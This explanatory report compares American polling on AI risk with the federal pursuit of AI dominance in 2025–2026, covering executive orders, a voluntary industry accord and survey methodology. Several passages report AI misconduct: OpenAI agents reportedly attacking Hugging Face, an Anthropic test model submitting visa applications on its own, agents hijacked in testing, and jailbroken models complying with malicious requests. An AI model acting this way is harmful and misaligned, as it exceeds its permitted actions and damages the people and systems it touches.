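# American public opinion on AI risk and the federal pursuit of AI dominance

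## What is being compared, and how polls measure it

Since January 2025 the United States government has treated artificial intelligence mainly as a contest the country has to win. An executive order President Donald Trump signed that month made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In a poll released on 30 September 2026, 86 percent of American adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

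Someone can want the United States to lead the world in AI and also want an outside body to check what American companies build. The order and the poll answer conflict only where a safety rule would slow development and the government will not accept the delay. How often that happens, and how many people would still choose the rule, depend a good deal on what the words mean and on who answered the question.

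### The federal stance and the risks people have in mind

The *dominance posture* is the federal stance since January 2025 that AI policy should aim mainly for the United States to lead the world in AI, with few binding rules on developers. People often defend this stance with the *race framing*, the argument that any AI policy should be judged by whether it keeps the United States ahead of China. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press).

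The race framing depends on the premises that safety rules would slow American developers enough to matter, that China would continue at full speed, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the harm the rules would have prevented. A person can reject any of these premises and still want American companies to be the best in the world. An official can also favour the dominance posture for reasons that have little to do with China, such as economic growth or a general dislike of regulation. So a poll showing that people are unmoved by the race with China would not show that they oppose American leadership in AI.

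*The gap* is the difference between what majorities tell pollsters they want from AI policy and what the federal government does. Most of what people want concerns *AI risk*, which here means any harm people fear from AI, including job loss, fraud and loss of human control. *Catastrophic risk* is the part of AI risk that involves mass harm, loss of human control or human extinction.

AI risk has to be defined this broadly because the people involved use the phrase for different things. For pollsters, it is in practice whatever the questionnaire lists. In the Pew Research Center study *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked about lost jobs, inaccurate information, impersonation, misuse of personal data, biased decisions and weaker connections between people. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked whether future AI systems could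 threaten human survival. Either set of answers could be reported as "Americans worry about AI", even though the two cover almost entirely separate worries.

Voters usually worry about how AI will affect their own lives. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, put job losses first, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. An official who sees AI as a race may think the biggest danger is that China gets ahead, which is a risk of having too little AI rather than too much. Officials also have to turn worries into rules that an agency can enforce, and different worries need different measures. A law against impersonation scams would not help Theusch, who might need a retraining scheme, and neither measure would deal with an AI system that escapes human control.

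A majority that is "worried about AI" may therefore be made up of several minorities with different worries. It is still a majority, but its size doesn't measure support for any particular law.

### Who answers a national poll

Pollsters estimate what some 260 million American adults think by surveying one or two thousand of them. This works if the people are chosen at random, because pollsters can then calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. They approximate random selection in a couple of ways.

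One way to reach respondents is through a *probability panel*, a standing group of people a research organisation recruits by random sampling, usually from home addresses. McClain and colleagues surveyed 5,410 members of Pew's panel in August 2024. Nearly every adult in the country has some chance of being invited to join that panel. The other way is to dial telephone numbers at random. Quinnipiac does this with live interviewers, who call a number at least three times if nobody answers, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*.

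An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up themselves, typically on a website and often for small rewards. The pollster then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026) of November 2026 reached 2,150 registered voters this way. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) also used an opt-in sample, surveying 5,154 adults through a market research company, with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. Opt-in samples are cheap and can be large, but a large sample can still be unrepresentative. If people who enjoy online surveys are also more at ease with AI than other people, even a survey of five thousand of them will overstate how comfortable the public is with AI.

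Probability panels invite people at random, but they still have a milder form of self-selection because most of those invited decline. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports that about 24.9 percent of sampled households joined AmeriSpeak, a probability panel, and that 29.7 percent of the members invited to one survey completed it. Together, these rates give an overall response rate of 7.4 percent. Unlike with an opt-in panel, though, the pollster knows whom it asked and what chance each person had of being asked.

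*Weighting* corrects for groups that are underrepresented among a poll's respondents. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20 percent of the population but only 10 percent of respondents. The pollster counts each young respondent as two people and everyone else as about 0.89 of a person, so that the sample's age mix matches the population's. Quinnipiac weights its adult samples by region, gender, age, education and race, and recently added party identification and 2024 presidential vote. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll uses more variables, including income, marital status, political ideology and how likely a person is to be online.

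Weighting corrects only for characteristics the pollster measures. If, among 50-year-old women with a college degree, those who agree to a survey feel differently about AI from those who decline, weighting by age, sex and education won't correct for the difference. This seems a more serious problem for polls about AI, where attitudes may be related to comfort online, than for polls about, say, road repairs.

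It also matters whether the pollster reports on all adults or only on registered voters. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,705 adults just after the November elections, and 1,352 of them said they were registered at their current address. They made up 79 percent of the sample before weighting and 76 percent after, a small sign that registered voters are more willing to answer polls. Ipsos and Quinnipiac rely on respondents to say whether they are registered. Fox News instead draws names at random from a national list of registered voters, so its sample doesn't depend on respondents' memory or honesty about registration. The question of what Americans want concerns all adults, but a member of Congress who is afraid of losing a seat has more reason to care about registered voters, especially those who will vote.

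### The margin of error, worked through

The margin of error says how far a poll's figure could easily be off because chance picked these people and not others. At the usual 95 percent confidence level it has this meaning: if the pollster drew a great many random samples of the same size, about 95 in 100 of them would land within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave some answer, the formula is

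margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so pollsters quote that case as the margin for the whole poll.

Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll had 1,202 respondents, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report on the results, *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). With *p* at 0.5, the margin-of-error formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,202), or about 2.8 percentage points, while Quinnipiac's published margin was 3.5.

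The difference is almost certainly the price of weighting. When some people count double and others count for less than one, the result leans heavily on a few respondents, and the sample behaves like a smaller one. Statisticians measure this with the *design effect*, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample design inflate the variance. The margin grows with the square root of the design effect, so one can work backwards: (3.5/2.83)² is about 1.5. In other words, Quinnipiac's 1,202 interviews carried about as much information as 780 or so from a perfect random sample. (In the invented case of the under-30s, the design effect would be only 1.1. Real pollsters adjust for many traits at once.)

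The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported a margin of error of 3.4 points "including the design effect" for its May survey of 1,316 adults, and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) of July used the same wording for 963 registered voters. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2016) warned that its margins did not include this adjustment, so a margin from that survey doesn't measure quite the same thing as one from 2026.

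The same arithmetic works for any poll that publishes its sample size and margin of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) is a useful check because it reports both the margin and the design effect, 1.67.

| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Simple margin | Published margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, May | 1,316 adults | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
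| Quinnipiac University Poll, July | 963 registered voters | 3.2 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 1,202 adults | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| AP-NORC, July | 1,165 adults | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 adults | 2.7 | 3.48 | 1.7 |
| Ipsos, November | 1,705 adults | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, November | 2,150 registered voters | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

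The odd one out is the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll. Its sample is opt-in and its pollsters weighted it on a dozen or so traits, and yet the published margin is just what the simple formula gives for 2,150 people picked at random. So it includes no visible allowance for the weighting. Worse, the formula assumes a random draw that never took place. The 2.1 looks tighter than Quinnipiac's 3.5, and a reader who took it for greater accuracy would be making a mistake. (Ipsos also sits close to the simple formula, but its respondents come from a probability panel, and a sample that starts out near the population's make-up needs less correction.)

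Margins of error grow quickly when a pollster divides the sample into subgroups. In its November survey, Ipsos gives a margin of 4.3 points for the 538 Democrats and 4.6 for the 477 Republicans. The margin for the difference between the parties combines both errors, √(4.3² + 4.6²), or about 6.3 points, so a five-point difference could be due to chance. Likewise, between two Quinnipiac polls with margins of 3.4 and 3.5 points, a shift over time of less than about five points on an evenly divided question could be due to chance.

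Sampling error could not plausibly account for the majority support for safety standards. At 86 percent support, the margin of error is narrower, about 2.4 points with the design effect included. The result could still be misleading because of who refused to talk, what the interviewer asked just before, or how the question was worded, none of which the margin covers.

### Matching opinion and following it

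Even if the polls are right, a match between policy and majority opinion doesn't show that opinion caused the policy. Political scientists who study opinion and policy therefore distinguish *congruence*, a match between a policy and what the majority wants, whatever the cause, from *responsiveness*, a change in policy that happens because opinion changed or because officials feared it.

Suppose 70 percent of a country's people want the government to license any company that trains a very large AI model. The finance ministry introduces such a licence because it needs the money from the fee, and no minister has looked at a poll on the subject. Policy and opinion now match, so there is congruence, but public opinion had no effect on the policy. The ministry would have introduced the licence even if only 20 percent had wanted it.

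A neighbouring country might have the same 70 percent in favour of a licence, but ministers who had planned no rules. They see the polls, worry about their seats, and pass a law that makes AI companies fill in a yearly disclosure form. Policy still doesn't match opinion, because the majority wanted a licence, but opinion did change what the government did. Counting only matches would give this government a lower score than the one whose policy matched opinion by luck.

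The two ideas require different evidence. A good poll and the text of the policy are enough to judge congruence if they date from about the same time and concern the same thing. The last condition is hard to meet. Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards did not specify who would write the standards, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that failed. If a government set up voluntary testing, some of the 86 percent might be satisfied and others might feel cheated, and the poll does not show how many.

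Polls alone can never establish responsiveness, because it is a claim about causes. Timing helps, since opinion, or officials' knowledge of it, has to come before the policy change. It also helps to compare lawmakers, for instance if those in close races shift their position while colleagues in safe seats, who face the same lobbyists and read the same news, do not. Internal memos and private polling are better evidence, but they rarely become public while the issue is still being decided. Public statements are weak evidence either way, since politicians have good reason both to claim they listen to voters and to deny that they gave in to pressure. Researchers also have to rule out other causes, such as an accident, a court decision or pressure from the industry.

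The influence of public opinion is hardest to observe when politicians act out of fear of it. If party leaders quietly drop a bill because they expect voters to hate it, the public has had an effect even though no law has changed and the polls may not have moved. A researcher who looked only for new laws would miss this effect.

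## The federal position on AI since January 2025

Federal AI policy since January 2025 has consisted almost entirely of executive orders, plans and voluntary agreements. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the agencies he runs. It can put duties on a private company only where Congress has already given the president that power by law, and the next president can cancel it immediately. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no safety law for *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Comparing federal policy with what majorities want therefore requires reading presidential documents and checking whom they bind.

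### The first months of 2025

President Donald Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order's firmest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The provision required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report the training to the Commerce Department and share the results of its safety tests. The order did not require companies to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model.

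Three days later, Trump signed the replacement, Executive Order 14179. The order gives "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" as the reasons for pursuing AI dominance (Federal Register, 2025). White House aides had 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review agencies' actions under Biden's order, so that agencies could suspend or undo those that stood in the way of AI dominance. The only fault in AI systems the order names is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It gave no agency a task on misuse, accidents or loss of control, and it did not replace the reporting requirement.

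Vice President JD Vance explained the new stance to other governments on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit series had begun in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, but Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He wanted American technology to remain the world standard and European governments to regulate it lightly. He also promised growth that would help workers and AI systems free of ideological bias.

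Vance said the loudest calls for safety rules often came from companies that already dominated the market, and that politicians should ask whether a rule protected the public or the incumbent. The main danger he named was hostile governments using AI for surveillance and propaganda. Near the end he acknowledged that not all safety concerns should be dismissed, but he proposed nothing to deal with them. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which China and dozens of other countries signed.

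### The safety work that stayed

The federal office responsible for testing advanced AI models has a new name, but its work has changed less. Biden's Commerce Department set it up as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation.

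CAISI still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for back doors in foreign models. He also told it to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. His announcement did not mention loss of control. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and gave NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements included no provision for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

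CAISI's testing has found safety problems, even though the office no longer has "safety" in its name. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI staff had found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw within one business day. CAISI also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around a model's refusals. The American models in the comparison complied with 8 percent.

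On 23 July 2025, as the 180-day deadline expired, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which contains more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. Most aim for speed, for example by cutting rules, issuing data centre permits faster and selling American AI to allies. The plan also recommends that NIST remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk.

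Yet the plan says far more about dangerous capabilities than the January order or the Paris speech. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks by helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for those risks and that agencies prepare for AI incidents. It also calls for research on how to control models and on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, and acknowledges that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier systems well. On biosecurity, it recommends that every institution with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. Someone who got the recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot would then still struggle to obtain the DNA.

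The DNA passage is the closest the plan comes to a hard safety rule, and it would bind universities and laboratories rather than AI companies. Frontier developers remained free to decide whether to test a model, whether to show it to CAISI and whether to release it if the tests went badly. The plan treats unpredictable behaviour mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It has no passage on the possibility that an AI system could escape human control.

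### The case for moving fast

Officials have made their case across separate orders and speeches, and it is stronger when these are read together. The first part of the case concerns China. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems at reasoning tasks. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the main training run took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold in Biden's order.

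A competitor that close and that frugal strengthens the race framing, because American companies could lose their lead if they were delayed by only a few months. People who fear what the Chinese military would do with better AI can therefore argue for speed on safety grounds. Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a programme to use AI in science, describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance".

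R1 also illustrates how rules written early can become outdated. Biden's officials had used computing power to identify potentially dangerous models, and within 15 months R1, a strong model, fell far below their threshold. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point in September 2026, when he told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

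Rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. If complying with AI rules cost $5 million a year, a company with sales of $10 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with sales of $5 million would have to close. Trump used the burden on start-ups to justify *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), his order against state AI laws.

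Economic growth is the most immediate argument for the federal position. Investment in data centres and their equipment has sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A rule that frightened investors could therefore hurt people who have no interest in AI.

The China argument is probably the strongest, but it depends on how large the American lead is. Trump said in September 2026, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." If he is right, American companies could spend an extra month or two on testing without losing the lead. If the lead is small, the argument for speed is much stronger, but Trump then has less basis for boasting of the lead as a reason not to work with China, as he did the same day.

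The argument against early rules works well against fixed technical thresholds like Biden's. It is weaker against requiring companies to report accidents or let outsiders inspect their safeguards, because neither requirement depends on predicting what next year's models will look like. Lawmakers could protect start-ups by exempting them, since few can afford to train a frontier model.

### A voluntary testing scheme in June 2026

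Concern about hacking first brought the administration back to frontier models in 2026. Officials drafted an order that would have encouraged developers to give the government 90 days of access to an advanced model before release. Trump was due to sign a version in May, but the White House postponed the signing amid complaints of overregulation. The order he signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

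Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and the two sides choose those partners together. With early access, a hospital or water company might find and repair weaknesses in its software before criminals have the same model.

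All of this is optional for the developer. Trump added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order's firm deadlines apply to agencies, which had to strengthen their own defences and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Prosecutors had to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

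The Congressional Research Service saw several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the problem. It also saw a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, towards security, such as protecting AI from attack. The definition of a covered model is consistent with that shift, because it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers.

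In a memorandum on 5 June, Trump told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He has not ordered companies to meet a comparable standard for the models they sell to everyone else.

By early July, the government had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The temporary ban seems inconsistent with an order under which no permission is required. It may also have made the 30-day review less voluntary in practice, since companies that saw a competitor's model suspended have good reason to accept an invitation to review.

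### The "hoax" posts and the September accord

In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, Amodei wrote that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness, and said companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, joined the call to slow down.

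Trump answered the next day from his golf resort at Doonbeg in Ireland. He said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also told reporters there that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

On Monday Trump went much further, writing on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Yet in the same posts, ABC News reports, he took credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The June order also shows that his administration took AI-assisted hacking seriously.

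The posts also reversed part of Vance's argument. In Paris, Vance had suspected large companies of wanting safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". It is hard to see how the same rules could both entrench these companies and ruin them. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, agreed with Trump on a podcast that people were too alarmed.

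Fifteen days after the posts, on 29 September, Trump signed a safety agreement with six companies at the White House. The September 2026 accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", carries the signatures of Amodei, Huang and Musk, as well as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. In practice a signatory has promised to:

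- put "robust internal controls" on its models, and watch what they can do and whether they behave as intended
- give its own oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways
- work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls are working
- set up a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the reports of the internal and external auditors

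The external audit goes beyond anything in the 2025 documents, but its value will depend heavily on the details. The auditor checks a company's own controls, so a company that sets itself an easy standard could pass an honest audit, and the reports go to the company's directors rather than to a regulator. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. In 2023, Biden's White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies, including every 2026 signatory except Musk's.

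The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that officials had announced no means of enforcing it. Its text leaves open the possibility of binding rules later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Zuckerberg described it to reporters as a start, but Trump still opposed federal legislation. Vance advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them the same day, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

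Commentators on the accord disagreed about whether companies can police themselves. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered it a positive step in many ways but said it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. His objection is about incentives. A promise without a penalty doesn't change the fact that a developer suffers immediately if it falls behind, while other people bear most of the damage from an accident.

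Trump presented the accord as reassurance, not as a way to slow AI down. He called it "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Earlier that day he had promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

### A new name and a task force

Also on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and all other documents except statutes. In AI research, *superintelligence* usually means a hypothetical system that outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. Trump's order gives the term a much wider meaning. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law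 already defines as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, such as a program that recommends films.

Order 14179 relies on the same definition, in the same section of the US Code. The change of name therefore brought no new systems under federal policy and gave developers no new duties. Trump did give his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A narrower definition could matter if Congress ever wrote it into a safety law. Some federal web pages use both terms, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep the old one.

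The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October, may have more practical effect. It is to coordinate the federal effort, in Trump's words, "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, and to protect Americans' interests (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

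The task force's first case came within days. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the task force's first action. Clayton and his three vice chairs warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, poor corrective action or "a failure to take responsibility". The warning was sharper than anything in the accord, but no new rule backed it.

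On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the division of work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of hacks, breaches and other failures. The president's science advisers are to write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The White House says nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

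The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published dates that the task force had agreed with the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, by which time each company also aims to have held a meeting of its independent board committee. These dates let outsiders check whether a company has kept its word, at least on the public steps. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

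### What changed by December 2026

The administration now acknowledges more kinds of risk than it did at the start. In January 2025 Trump's order named only ideological bias as a fault in AI systems. By June 2026 he had put the NSA in charge of judging how well models can hack. A month after the "hoax" posts, his task force commissioned a report on the control of models, among other things. Trump's tone has also softened slightly. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said of AI on 4 December. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

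Officials have also taken on work that nobody in the administration was doing in early 2025. They now have a standing task force and plans for an incident-reporting system. Since President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they have also had an agreement with China on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They have shown that they will suspend a model if they are worried enough about it.

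What a frontier developer has to do under general federal AI policy has changed much less:

| Measure | What it means for a frontier developer | If the developer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Had to report very large training runs and safety test results | Breach of a legal duty |
| Order 14179, January 2025 | No safety duty | Nothing |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | May let CAISI test its models | Nothing |
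| Order 14409, June 2026 | May give the government up to 30 days' early access | Nothing |
| September 2026 accord | Has promised controls, monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee | No penalty announced |

The accord's promises cover more than Biden's reporting rule, which never required an outside auditor. But Biden's rule rested on a statute. Whether the accord would protect people better depends on how faithfully the companies carry it out, and there is little evidence yet because the first deadline is still weeks away.

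The federal government's aim has not changed since January 2025. The phrase "global AI dominance" appears in both the January 2025 and June 2026 orders, and Trump put leading the world first when he described the new task force. He still treats competition with China as the main reason not to restrain developers. Companies have promised the president that they will have an auditor by 1 January 2027, but no law requires them to.

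## National surveys on worry about AI and on regulation

Most American adults worry about AI, and most want the government to regulate it more. Pollsters have repeatedly found both majorities since 2024, using different samples and questions. It is less clear whether worry is still growing, which harms people have in mind, and whom they would trust to prevent those harms.

### The public and the experts in 2024

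Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, so their answers were not judgements of Trump's AI policy. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the increased use of AI in daily life made 51 percent more concerned than excited and 11 percent more excited than concerned, while 38 percent felt both equally.

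Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, between August and October 2024. They were far more cheerful than the public about AI's effects, though not about the quality of its output:

| Percent who… | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| are more concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| expect a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| expect AI to benefit them personally | 24 | 76 |
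| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64 | 39 |
| are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
| are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |

Pew's researchers found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. They didn't weight the answers, because nobody has reliable figures on who works in the field, so the results describe only the experts who replied. Those experts know more about AI than most people do, but they have also built careers on it, and the survey can't separate the effects of knowledge and career interest. Career interest may matter, since 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

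AI experts were more pessimistic than the public about some jobs. McClain and colleagues found that 62 percent of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public.

The public and the experts nearly agreed on regulation. Pew asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About six in ten adults and 56 percent of the experts chose "not far enough". Another 21 percent of the experts weren't sure, which leaves fewer than a quarter who worried more about too much regulation. Since most of the experts, who understand the technology, shared the public's concern, it would be hard to attribute that concern to ignorance alone.

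### Concern since 2021

Pew has asked whether people are concerned or excited six times. Pew Research Center (2026) gives all the results, the latest from a survey of 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
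| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the share rose from 38 to 52 percent. A change in Pew's wording can't explain this jump. The 2021 question opened with a sentence describing AI programs, but Pew was already using the current wording in December 2022. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. Tech Brew (2025) also connects the rise to ChatGPT's release, which put AI constantly in the news.

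Since then the total has hardly changed, even though many more people now use AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with a third in 2024, though Pew worded the question slightly differently in the two years.

Overall concern has held steady, but it has changed considerably within age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, the first time it has reached a majority. Over the same period, it fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64. Changes of 12 or 13 points are probably too large to be due to chance alone, even for groups of this size. Adults under 30 used to be the age group most excited about AI, but the share who were more excited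 than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11 percent in 2026.

Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University shows a different trend from Pew's. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Pew's question measures how people feel about AI in daily life, while Gallup's measures what they think of its effects, so people may have found AI more useful for a while without becoming less uneasy about it. Gallup's results for young adults are consistent with Pew's. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who see more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026.

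Worry about jobs has grown more clearly than worry about AI in general. Pew found that 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Gallup asked about a 10-year period and found an increase from 73 to 79 percent in one year. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI would do to the number of jobs, without setting a period, and 65 percent expected fewer jobs.

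The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has the best evidence on short-term change because it interviewed mostly the same people twice, so chance differences between samples matter much less. It interviewed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,241 of them answered again in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over 10 years fell from 42 to 39 percent, which is within the margin of error (Annenberg, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

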